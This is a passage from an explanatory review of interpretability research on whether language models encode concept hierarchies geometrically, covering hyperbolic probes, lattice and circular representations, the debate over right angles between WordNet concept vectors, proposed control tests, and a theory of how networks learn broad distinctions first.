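| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million | French speech | 0.13 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94 million | environmental sounds | 0.07 |

The best correlation is clearly positive but modest. The same method reached 0.82 on parse trees with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Probes with only two output dimensions placed the largest groups of mammals sensibly but missed the exact links. The scores peaked at intermediate layers, which suggests the models build much of this structure after looking up the token embeddings.

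The speech models show that a probe can score above zero even when the network has learned nothing about the taxonomy. A model trained on French speech has little opportunity to learn that a hunting dog is a dog, yet it scored almost as high as the model trained on English. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound, since "dog" and "hunting dog" share a word. Shared words can also raise text models' scores, and the only untrained network in the comparison was a speech model, so some of Llama 2's score of 0.42 may come from this overlap. The overlap is unlikely to explain the whole score, because the Pythia models' scores more than double with size even though every model receives the same tokens.

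The train-test split also limits the result. The researchers held out some nouns from every category instead of whole subtrees, so the probe may have learned each category's position separately.

The target distances are also questionable. Counting WordNet links gives the rare category "chordate" as much weight as "bird", and it requires the probe to predict the distance from "dog" to "river" as accurately as the distance from "dog" to "cat". Orhan and colleagues therefore tried a second probe that only had to place linked concepts closer together than unlinked ones. It ranked a noun's true neighbours better and showed a similar pattern of improvement during the models' training.

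### Curved space

In flat space, a large tree needs many dimensions because each branch needs its own direction. Hyperbolic space is curved, and the room in it grows exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of concepts in a tree grows with depth. If every concept has three children, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 concepts ten steps below the root. A circle of radius 10 in the flat plane has a circumference of about 63, so the concepts would have to crowd together. In the hyperbolic plane the circumference is 2π sinh(10), or about 69,000, which leaves more than one unit for each concept. The shortest route between two distant points also bends towards the centre, much as a route through a tree runs up to a shared ancestor and down again. Two hyperbolic dimensions can therefore hold a large tree with little distortion of its distances.

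*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) used this property to look for parse trees, with a probe that maps BERT's activations into hyperbolic space and measures distances there. The results suggest that such a probe may be more sensitive to grammar, and that flat probes may underestimate how much grammar BERT represents. But the hyperbolic probe's curvature is adjustable, and at zero curvature it becomes the flat probe, so with ideal training it can never fit the training data worse. Because the curvature belongs to the probe, a higher score doesn't show that BERT's own activation space is curved. The study also looked only at sentences, so it leaves open whether a hyperbolic probe would recover a taxonomy of concepts better than a flat one.

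Some researchers train a space to hold a hierarchy instead of testing whether a network has already learned one. Nickel and Kiela's Poincaré embeddings (2017) start from a list of related words and move points in hyperbolic space until related words lie close together. In *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025), Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues report that a five-dimensional version places the correct relatives of WordNet's mammals at an average rank of 1.26, where 1 is perfect.

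Anabalón and colleagues reproduced a version of WordNet with 82,115 nouns and one parent per noun in three dimensions, without error. One of the dimensions acts as time does in Einstein's special relativity. A concept can descend only from concepts in its past, and its parent is the nearest of these. Their method gives every noun a random position in space, then moves the nouns in time until each pair in WordNet is in the right order. It then relocates any noun that still has the wrong parent.

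A perfect fit of this kind is not evidence about how a language model represents animals, because the method does not use a language model. The fit also does not depend on what the nouns mean, so the method would presumably fit a nonsense taxonomy that classed owls as furniture just as well. Similarly, if researchers fine-tune a language model on WordNet pairs, any hierarchy in its activations may come from the fine-tuning. To learn about the original network, they have to freeze its weights and train only the probe. Even then, part of the tree may come from the probe, as the flat example showed.

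### Lattices and concepts with several parents

A tree allows each concept one parent, but WordNet often gives more. Anabalón and colleagues counted 2,213 nouns with at least two parents. These nouns and their descendants all have more than one route to the root. They total 21,524 nouns (26% of all nouns), one of which has twelve routes.

A lattice can represent such cases. It orders concepts from specific to general, and any two concepts have a closest shared ancestor (their join) and a closest shared descendant (their meet). Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, builds lattices from tables of objects and attributes. If a table lists owls and bats as flying, and bats and platypuses as furry, then "bat" falls under both "flying animal" and "furry animal", although neither category contains the other.

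*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, by Bo Xiong, proposes that language models encode such a table geometrically. Each attribute m has a direction ℓₘ and a threshold τₘ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · ℓₘ ≥ τₘ

The inequality selects a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so a child concept lies inside each of its parents. The attribute directions can be a flat list, because the hierarchy comes from which objects have which attributes.

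Xiong proves that a lattice always results, but the proof applies to any table of yes-or-no answers, even one filled in at random, so finding a lattice is no evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis depends on whether the model's geometry gives the right table and the right parent concepts.

To test this, Xiong took five groups of concepts from WordNet: animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition. The animal set has 7,342 concepts and 100 attributes, such as "can fly". WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose them and assign them to concepts. Xiong then applied discriminant analysis to the models' final activations to find a direction and a threshold for each attribute.

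The first test measured how well these directions recovered GPT-4o's answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. On Llama 3.1 8B, these directions scored 82.5% for animals and 71.5% for events, while random directions scored 45.3% and 48.6%. A high score shows that one language model's activations agree with another's labels.

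The second test used WordNet's own hierarchy, which makes it more independent. It scored how far concept A falls under concept B with the formula

Inclusion(A, B) = Σₘ wₘ σ(aₘ) / Σₘ wₘ

Here aₘ measures how strongly A points along attribute m, and σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. The weight wₘ is large for attributes prominent in B. "Owl" should therefore score highly as a kind of bird if it has the attributes typical of birds, whatever else it has.

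| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | F1 for animals (%) | F1 for events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| Simple averages | 66.7 | 59.1 |
| Discriminant analysis | 77.1 | 68.3 |

Simple averages alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over chance for animals. Discriminant analysis usually scored higher, but on plants in Mistral 7B it scored 57.1%, compared with 60.5% for simple averages. Larger versions of Llama 3 did somewhat better on physical concepts and much better on abstract ones.

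In the third test, Xiong's method ranked the correct joins and meets higher than both baselines did, but its examples are more convincing for joins. For "dog" and "wolf", the suggested joins include "predator", "animal" and "canine". For "horse" and "zebra", the suggested meets include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. Here the method seems to be finding similar words rather than shared descendants. The formula may be part of the reason, because it gives a meet a high value only for attributes that the two concepts have in common, whereas a meet should have all the attributes of both.

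### Circles and curves

Some sets of concepts have an order but no hierarchy. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report that language models represent months around a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. They trace both shapes to regularities in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them.

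An ideal circle places the twelve months 30 degrees apart, with month k at

(cos 30k°, sin 30k°)

If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months have a squared distance of about 0.27 and opposite months a squared distance of 4. December is as close to January as January is to February. Neither coordinate means much by itself, so the circle is a single feature with two dimensions.

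The distances between months distinguish a circle from a tree or a flat list. In a tree that groups months into seasons, January and February are two links apart, while February is four links from both March and July. On a circle, February is equally close to January and March. In a flat list, every pair is the same distance apart. Researchers can therefore tell a tree from a circle by checking whether neighboring months are farther apart when they belong to different seasons.

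Linear probes can easily miss that months are arranged in a circle. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive months from the rest, so a probe for "summer month" would succeed. Xiong's method would then produce a lattice with "summer month" as a parent of June, July and August, but the lattice would not show that December is next to January. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues and acknowledges that cyclic and continuous concepts may violate its assumptions.

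The curve of historical years is a manifold, a shape that looks flat at close range but may bend overall. If the curve bends, the straight-line distance between 1800 and 2000 can be much shorter than the distance along it, so a probe that maps years to equal steps along a straight line may fail. A better test is to hold out some years and predict their activations from those of neighbouring years. On a smooth curve, 1950 should lie close to the stretch between 1949 and 1951. If the network grouped years into decades, there should be a jump between 1949 and 1950.

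A network may also combine shapes. "Month" can be a child of "unit of time" while the twelve months form a circle, so it makes sense to test levels and groups of concepts separately instead of looking for one shape that fits the whole vocabulary.

### Choosing between shapes

Direct comparisons of rival geometries are rare. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) compares Xiong's inclusion score with its own method, which needs only the unembedding vectors. To test whether "animal" is a parent of "dog", this method takes the point halfway along the vector for "dog" and subtracts the model's score for "dog" at that point from its score for "animal". It counts "animal" as a parent if the difference is larger than the average difference when random tokens replace "dog".

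| Model and category | Xiong's score (random baseline) | Ma and Wolfinger's score (random baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, animals | 0.56 (0.48) | 0.73 (0.51) |
| Phi-2, plants | 0.42 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.52) |
| Pythia 70M, animals | 0.46 (0.51) | 0.92 (0.54) |
| Pythia 70M, cognition | 0.50 (0.49) | 0.45 (0.54) |

Xiong's score fell below its random baseline in five of the eight combinations of model and category. This is a poor result for the lattice method, but Phi-2 and the smallest Pythia model are much smaller than the models in Xiong's study, and the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method. The rival method favours any child with a short unembedding vector, whatever the parent, so some of its success may reflect vector length. The test also covered only whether each word belongs to one broad category, so a method could pass it without getting any of the levels between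 "dog" and "animal" right.

A fair comparison would give every method the same activations and the same held-out concepts, including whole subtrees, and score them all on the same predictions. Fit to the training concepts is a poor way to compare them because some shapes include others as special cases. A hyperbolic probe can always match a flat one, and a lattice can represent any tree, so the more flexible shape should never fit worse. The extra flexibility is justified only if it also improves predictions on the held-out concepts.

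Each method also needs a null baseline. Researchers can keep the tree but shuffle which noun goes where, then repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the layer and training the probe. They can also test the method on artificial activations arranged in a known shape, such as a circle. If it finds a tree there, its results on a real network are weak evidence of how that network's concepts are arranged.

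Hu and colleagues found that changing the prompt moved activations for abstract words in more varied directions than activations for concrete words. A shape that fits "justice" and "freedom" in one prompt template may not fit in another, so shapes should be compared across several templates.

Concepts are most informative when the shapes make different predictions about them. For example, "dog" has two parents in WordNet, "canine" and "domestic animal". If a network stores a lattice with both parents, "dog" should be closer to "domestic animal" than "wolf" is, but not if it stores only the tree in which dogs are canines. Researchers could fit both shapes with all second parents left out, then check whether the activations predict the omitted parents. If they do not, the simpler tree is enough.

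## Testing for hierarchy by right angles between concept vectors

Squared distances between concept vectors match distances in a tree exactly when each child concept adds a new direction at right angles to everything above it. Park and colleagues derived a similar prediction from how steering should work, and found the right angles for hundreds of WordNet concepts in the unembedding vectors of two language models. Critics found much the same geometry in lists of random words, so the evidence for hierarchy has to come from results that random words cannot reproduce.

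### From steering to right angles

Adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely to come next. Park and colleagues also require that it not change the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word, because a vector that changed those odds would mix "animal" with "mammal". It should also not affect unrelated properties, such as whether the next word is French.

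The rule for next-token probabilities turns this requirement into geometry. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y and v(animal) the concept vector. The log odds of "dog" against "robin" are the dot product of the activation with g(dog) − g(robin), so adding v(animal) to the activation changes them by

v(animal) · (g(dog) − g(robin))

This must be zero, so "dog" and "robin" have the same dot product with v(animal). The same argument applies to any two animal words and to any two non-animal words, so all animal words share one value and all other words share another. Park and colleagues set the value for non-animal words to zero by choosing the origin. They then choose the length of v(animal) so that the value for animal words equals its squared length, ‖v(animal)‖².

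In this idealised picture, dogs and robins count equally as animals. People do not treat categories this way, as their faster reaction times for robins than for chickens showed. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to match the picture only roughly, with the values for animal words scattered around a common average.

The next step is to subtract the parent's vector from the child's. The dot product of v(bird) − v(animal) with a token's vector is

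- ‖v(bird)‖² − ‖v(animal)‖² for birds,
- −‖v(animal)‖² for other animals,
- 0 for everything else.

Adding this difference to an activation raises the odds of birds against other animals, without changing the odds between two birds or between two other animals. It is therefore the steering vector for being a bird rather than some other animal. Steering towards "animal" must not affect that choice. Park and colleagues work in a space where concepts that must not affect each other have perpendicular vectors, so

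v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

The hierarchical vectors in the earlier owl example have this property. "Bird" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to v(animal), (1, 0, 0, 0). Similarly, v(animal) is perpendicular to the difference between any two of its children, and the step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "owl".

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative. Three alternatives make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. The vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the triangle.

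### Whitening and the causal inner product

The probabilities do not determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector γ₀, and replace

γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀), and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Every probability stays the same, but the angles can change. A claim about right angles therefore needs a reason for preferring one A to another.

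Park and colleagues choose A so that the vectors for concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and they call the resulting way of measuring angles the causal inner product. Gender and language are one such pair of concepts, because a writer can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to the French "roi" without changing the gender.

Listing all the independent pairs is impractical, so they estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors:

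g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally. If the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second, whitening halves the first relative to the second. This undoes the stretch in the earlier two-dimensional example, so (2, 1) and (2, −1) return to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

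To estimate a concept vector, Park and colleagues used a variant of discriminant analysis. It finds a direction u along which the concept's words have a high average and little spread, then sets the length:

u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖

v = (u · m) u

Here m is the average of the whitened vectors for the concept's words, and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors alone, estimated with shrinkage. The second formula makes the dot product of m and v equal ‖v‖², as the theory requires. Using m as the concept vector would be simpler, but Park and colleagues found that individual words' scores then varied more.

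### Tests on Gemma and Llama 3

The main experiments used Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet concept, Park and colleagues collected all the words below it in the hierarchy, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. When a concept had several parents, they used only one.

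They first tested whether each concept had a vector. They estimated the vector, v, from 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each word's dot product with v by ‖v‖², so the theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors as a control, so that each word received another word's vector, held-out members scored close to 0.

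They then measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The theory predicts a cosine of 0. It was close to 0 for the real concepts and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random concept. But it was also close to 0 when they shuffled the unembeddings, which removes all connection between words and vectors.

Park and colleagues suspected that the nested word lists were responsible, because every word listed under "bird" is also listed under "animal". They repeated the test with an independent 70% sample of the words for each concept, so a word could be in the "bird" sample but not the "animal" sample. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2.

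They also computed how steering towards a parent concept would change the model's choices between words. The table gives the average change in log odds, with the standard deviation across word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for the parent pair | Child pair | Change for the child pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
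| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering from "plant" to "animal" multiplied the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly changed on average. The odds for individual pairs did change, and a shift of one standard deviation (1.22 in log-odds) multiplies or divides them by more than three.

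Results for verbs in Gemma and nouns in Llama 3 8B were similar. Without whitening, the right angles disappeared from Gemma.

### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not form a hierarchy. One set contained emotions, with "bliss" and "relief" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. Another contained five lists of random objects, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These example words come from an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*.

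The emotions and the random lists both produced right angles like those for animals. The random lists also formed polytopes. Golechha and colleagues then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and again found right angles and polytopes for the animal categories.

The emotion result is the weakest part of the objection. In Park and colleagues' theory, every word outside a category scores 0 on it, so words for joy should score 0 on "sadness", just as words for mammals should score 0 on "bird". The theory represents the contrast between joy and sadness as the difference between their vectors. Golechha and colleagues instead expected the two vectors to point in opposite directions because joy and sadness are opposites.

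The objection to polytopes is much stronger. Three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. Finding that the vectors for mammals, birds and fish form a triangle is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

Golechha and colleagues first point out that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening also makes vectors more nearly perpendicular by removing correlations they share. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors almost exactly perpendicular. Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so its token vectors can be only approximately perpendicular.

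This explains only part of the result, because the test compares v(animal) with v(bird) − v(animal), and both include v(animal). If v(animal) and v(bird) were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be about −0.71 rather than 0. The nested word lists explain the rest.

### Why nested word lists produce right angles

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one. They use "blegg" for *a*, *b* and *c*, and "lant" for *a* only. "Blegg" is then the parent of "lant", although neither word means anything.

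They use a + b + c as the vector for "blegg", but with that choice the parent is not perpendicular to child minus parent, because the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. Park and colleagues' rule for lengths gives (a + b + c)/3, the average of the three tokens. With the corrected vector, the example works:

parent · (child − parent) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The same happens with any nested lists of perpendicular words. If a parent has N words, its average contains each of them with weight 1/N. Its dot product with any one of those words, with the average of any subset, or with itself is therefore 1/N, so the two terms always cancel. Park and colleagues derive this result for averages of random vectors in an appendix, using the example of a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

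They do not take the calculation further, but it also accounts for the control with random parents. Suppose a parent has six words and a child has two, with no words in common. The dot product between the two averages is now 0, so

parent · (child − parent) = 0 − 1/6

The parent has length √(1/6) and the difference has length √(1/2 + 1/6) = √(2/3), which makes the cosine −0.5. In general, for a parent with N words and an unrelated child with m, the cosine is

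−√(m / (m + N))

Meaningless word lists therefore also pass this control, giving 0 for their true parents and a clearly negative value for random ones. A baseline with random or shuffled parents can show that not every pair of concepts gives a right angle, but it cannot distinguish a learned hierarchy from nested lists. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, which used a shuffled-parent baseline on Gemma, found the same pattern in embeddings calculated from word co-occurrence and concluded that the pattern need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

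The calculation uses averages, whereas Park and colleagues used the discriminant estimator. The difference should be small for random or shuffled vectors, because whitening gives them roughly equal variance in every direction. With enough shrinkage, C is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix and v is close to the average. The near-zero cosines for shuffled vectors support this.

The calculation applies only partly to real categories. The average animal word still has a dot product of exactly ‖v(animal)‖² with the animal vector, because the estimator sets the vector's length that way. But v(bird) is no longer the average of the bird words, and the estimator uses a different covariance matrix for birds than for animals, so the cancellation is only approximate. Park and colleagues say that the two estimators give similar vectors, so nested lists probably explain much of the result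 from the full word lists, but this calculation cannot show exactly how much.

### What the nonsense lists cannot reproduce

The test with independent samples is better evidence, because the same calculation no longer predicts a right angle for random vectors. Each 70% sample for "bird" shares only about 70% of its words with the sample for "animal". The dot product between the two averages stays at 1/N, but the parent's dot product with itself rises to 1/(0.7N) because its average now includes fewer words, so the terms no longer cancel. For a child one-third the size of its parent, the predicted cosine is −0.19.

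| Word lists | Calculated for random vectors | Shuffled Gemma vectors | Real Gemma vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the child's words also in the parent's list | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Independent 70% samples | −0.19 | about −0.2 | about 0 |
| Unrelated parent three times the child's size | −0.50 | not reported | far from 0 |

The calculation matches the shuffled vectors well, but not the real ones in the second row. With real vectors, bird words missing from the animal sample score about as high on "animal" as the words in it. The right angle remains because the animal vector generalises to new words, which a vector for random objects could not do.

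Golechha and colleagues instead propose that cosines should count as evidence only if they are clearly smaller than 1/√n. But nested lists of words whose vectors are exactly perpendicular give a cosine of exactly 0, so a smaller cosine is not necessarily better evidence. A cosine near 0 is informative when the null baseline, processed in the same way, gives a value that is not near 0.

Even with independent samples, the test has a weakness when a parent's children divide up all its words. The parent's average is then the weighted average of theirs, so the dot products of the parent with each child minus the parent have a weighted average of 0, however the model arranges the children. Birds could score far too high on "animal" and fish far too low, and the errors would cancel. The theory predicts a value near 0 for every child, so the spread across siblings is more informative than the average.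 Park and colleagues plotted the value for each concept, which makes their result stronger than an average would be.

The objection does not undermine the 70/30 test either, because held-out words scored close to 1, and close to 0 with shuffled vectors. The test has some leakage, because the word lists include variants such as "dog" and "dogs", and Park and colleagues do not describe keeping them on the same side of the split. But when He and colleagues separated such variants in their own probes, the effect was only small, so leakage is unlikely to explain the result. The test splits each category by word rather than by subtree, so it shows that a vector for "animal" exists, but not that the vector extends to a class of animals missing from the training words.

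Park and colleagues found that concepts close together in WordNet, such as the siblings "bird" and "mammal", had similar vectors. When they shuffled the unembeddings, parents and children stayed similar because their word lists overlapped, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. The similarity between siblings therefore reflects something the model learned. It is evidence against a flat arrangement in which every concept is unrelated to every other, but it does not show which concept is the parent.

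The steering table is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a vector changes the log odds between two words by the same amount in every context, so Park and colleagues could calculate the table from the unembedding vectors alone. The table does not show how a model's text changes. They also estimated the steering vectors from all the available words, including those in the table.

Random lists would produce a similar table. Take two lists of 50 random words each and assume that the whitened vectors are independent, with variance 1 in each of 2,048 coordinates. The difference between the two averages has length

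√(2048/50 + 2048/50) ≈ 9

Adding a vector of length one in that direction changes the log odds between the two lists by about 9 on average. It leaves the odds between two sublists of either list almost unchanged on average, for the same reason that nested lists produce right angles. The change for individual pairs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, close to the 1.1 to 1.5 in the table. This calculation again uses averages rather than the discriminant estimator, and it gives smaller changes for longer lists. Even so, the table needs held-out words and a comparison with random lists before it can count as evidence for hierarchy.

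### Removing the nested lists

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested concepts without nested word lists. They were mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, whose definitions determine exactly which structures fall under which others. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each structure, and Gangloff estimated that structure's concept vector from other models' activations at the end of each text. A text written for a child concept was not automatically included in its parent's set.

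When Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to these concepts, the parent's vector was not perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. The models had still learned much about how the structures are related. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements about which objects belong to a structure from near misses, such as the claim that a particular non-abelian group is abelian. On the larger of two models, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 98% of the time, after training only on statements about other structures. The absence of right angles is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the hierarchy.

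Gangloff's study shows that the right angles do not automatically appear wherever a model correctly places one concept under another. It does not refute Park and colleagues' findings about unembedding vectors, because it uses activations inside the model, multi-token names and whole texts, any of which could explain the different results.

### Which changes to the space should count

Yao and colleagues recommend stating which transformations of the space a claim is supposed to survive. They compare three families, from the broadest to the narrowest:

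| Allowed changes | Properties that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix and any shift | straight lines, the dimension of a subspace, whether subspaces intersect |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and any shift | the above, and angles |
| Isometry: rotation or reflection and any shift | the above, and distances |

If "bird" minus "animal" is perpendicular to "animal", it remains so under the changes in the second and third rows, but not under every change in the first. Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues describe the dispute between Park's and Golechha's groups as being about which inner product supports the claim that these vectors are perpendicular.

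Whitening removes part of this dependence. If a researcher stretches or skews the unembedding space, recalculates the covariance matrix, and then whitens the space, the whitened vectors are the same as before except for a rotation or reflection, so the angles between them do not change. Yao and colleagues judge an analysis as a whole rather than step by step, and by that rule this procedure followed by a cosine passes.

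The covariance still has to be chosen. Park and colleagues give every token equal weight, so a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". Weighting tokens by their frequency could produce different angles. A consistent way of measuring angles also doesn't answer the objection from Golechha and colleagues, since it consistently gives right angles for nonsense lists too.

Some independent evidence suggests that whitening exposes meaningful structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding vectors and found that the learned features had no coherent meaning without whitening. This supports whitening the vectors first, but it does not show that a right angle between concept vectors is evidence of hierarchy.

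Three of the four researchers who proposed the original theory have since questioned whether any fixed set of angles is right. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two activations by how much their next-token probabilities differ. They show that ordinary flat geometry cannot fully capture this structure. Like Yao and colleagues, they object to treating a vector used to read a concept as one that can be added to an activation.

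Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the probability-weighted average of the tokens' unembedding vectors, adds the probe vector, and converts the result back. They prove that, for a given change in the probe's score, this method changes the next-token distribution as little as possible, as measured by a standard divergence. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, they steered a verb towards its third-person form. Ordinary steering also raised the probability of the unrelated word "to", whereas dual steering mostly moved probability from words such as "maintain" to "maintains".

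This work keeps the original requirement that steering should not change other choices, but it no longer relies on a single flat space. Right angles in the whitened unembeddings may therefore only approximate the geometry that matters for the model's predictions. Park and colleagues also say that their whitening method applies only to the final layer, which leaves open how to measure angles in earlier layers.

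### Controls for a sound test

The most important control is to keep a child's words out of the parent's vector. To test "bird", a researcher can estimate "animal" from fish, mammals and other animals, then measure how strongly birds share it. A single cosine is a poor measure here, because noise in the parent's vector makes it longer and pushes the cosine below 0. A ratio avoids this problem:

R = (p₁ · c) / (p₁ · p₂)

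Here c is the average vector for birds, and p₁ and p₂ are the average vectors for two separate groups of other animals, such as fish and mammals. Suppose birds are (1, 1, 0, 0), fish are (1, 0, 1, 0) and mammals are (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents "animal". The dot product between any two groups is 1, so R = 1 and birds share as much with fish as mammals do. For words with no animal component, R should be close to 0. In a flat network, p₁ · p₂ is close to 0 and the ratio is meaningless, so the researcher must first check that p₁ · p₂ is clearly larger than it is for shuffled vectors.

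Gangloff used a similar ratio, dividing the score of a child's texts on the parent's vector by the score of the parent's own texts. In one model, the ratio averaged 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for those five steps away. Across all the models, unrelated structures at the same distance scored about as high as ancestors, so the ratio measured closeness rather than inclusion. A test for hierarchy should therefore include unrelated concepts at the same distances as the ancestors.

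The null baselines should remove the learned structure and keep everything else. Researchers can shuffle the unembedding vectors, use an untrained network, or build nested lists of random words with the same sizes as the real categories. They should repeat the whitening, sampling and estimation each time. Random parents are still useful for comparison, but they should match the real parents in size, because the expected cosine in the formula for unrelated lists depends on the sizes.

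Meaningful categories that cut across the taxonomy are a harder comparison than random word lists, because their words are related. "Pet", for example, includes some birds, fish and mammals. If "pet" and its subsets give angles as close to 90 degrees as "animal" and "bird" do, the test is detecting related words in general, and the right angles are not specific to the taxonomy.

Researchers should also report the value for every child and repeat the analysis without whitening and with tokens weighted by frequency. For steering, they should measure the effect on held-out words and compare it with the effect of a vector of the same length estimated from random lists.

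## Where hierarchical geometry comes from in training

Nested word lists can produce right angles by themselves, but they cannot explain why "bird" and "mammal" have similar vectors in Gemma, because that similarity disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Gemma must have learned it, even though it was trained only to predict the next token and was never given a taxonomy. The best-developed explanations attribute such geometry to regularities in the training data, and that origin affects what a positive test for hierarchy can prove.

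### Strong distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output ŷ predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. One weight matrix turns the input into a hidden activation, and another turns the hidden activation into predictions:

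ŷ = W₂W₁x

The network is linear, so a single matrix could compute the same function. But the network learns differently from a single matrix, because the effect of changing W₁ depends on the current value of W₂, and vice versa.

The analysis splits the table of items and properties into modes, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. If training starts from small random weights, the network learns each mode independently, along an S-shaped curve. A weak mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the time needed to learn it is about

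t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

Here ε is the mode's initial strength, and τ depends on the learning rate. The network therefore learns the modes with the largest singular values first.

An example with four items shows why these tend to be the broad distinctions. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table gives the number of properties each pair of items shares.

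| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for each animal and −3 for each plant. The result is three times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The learning times below are in arbitrary units and assume an initial strength of 0.001.

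| Pattern across the items | Distinction | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Learning time, two matrices | Learning time, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | none (all items alike) | 7 | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animal or plant | 3 | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | canary or salmon | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | oak or rose | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The hidden activations separate in the same order. When the network has learned only the first mode, it represents all four items identically. After it learns the animal–plant mode, the canary and the salmon still have the same representation, but their cosine similarity with the oak has fallen to 0.21. At the end of training, the canary has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the salmon and 0.14 with the oak. The theory also explains why Rumelhart's network, which was trained on plants and animals, separated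 its concepts in this order.

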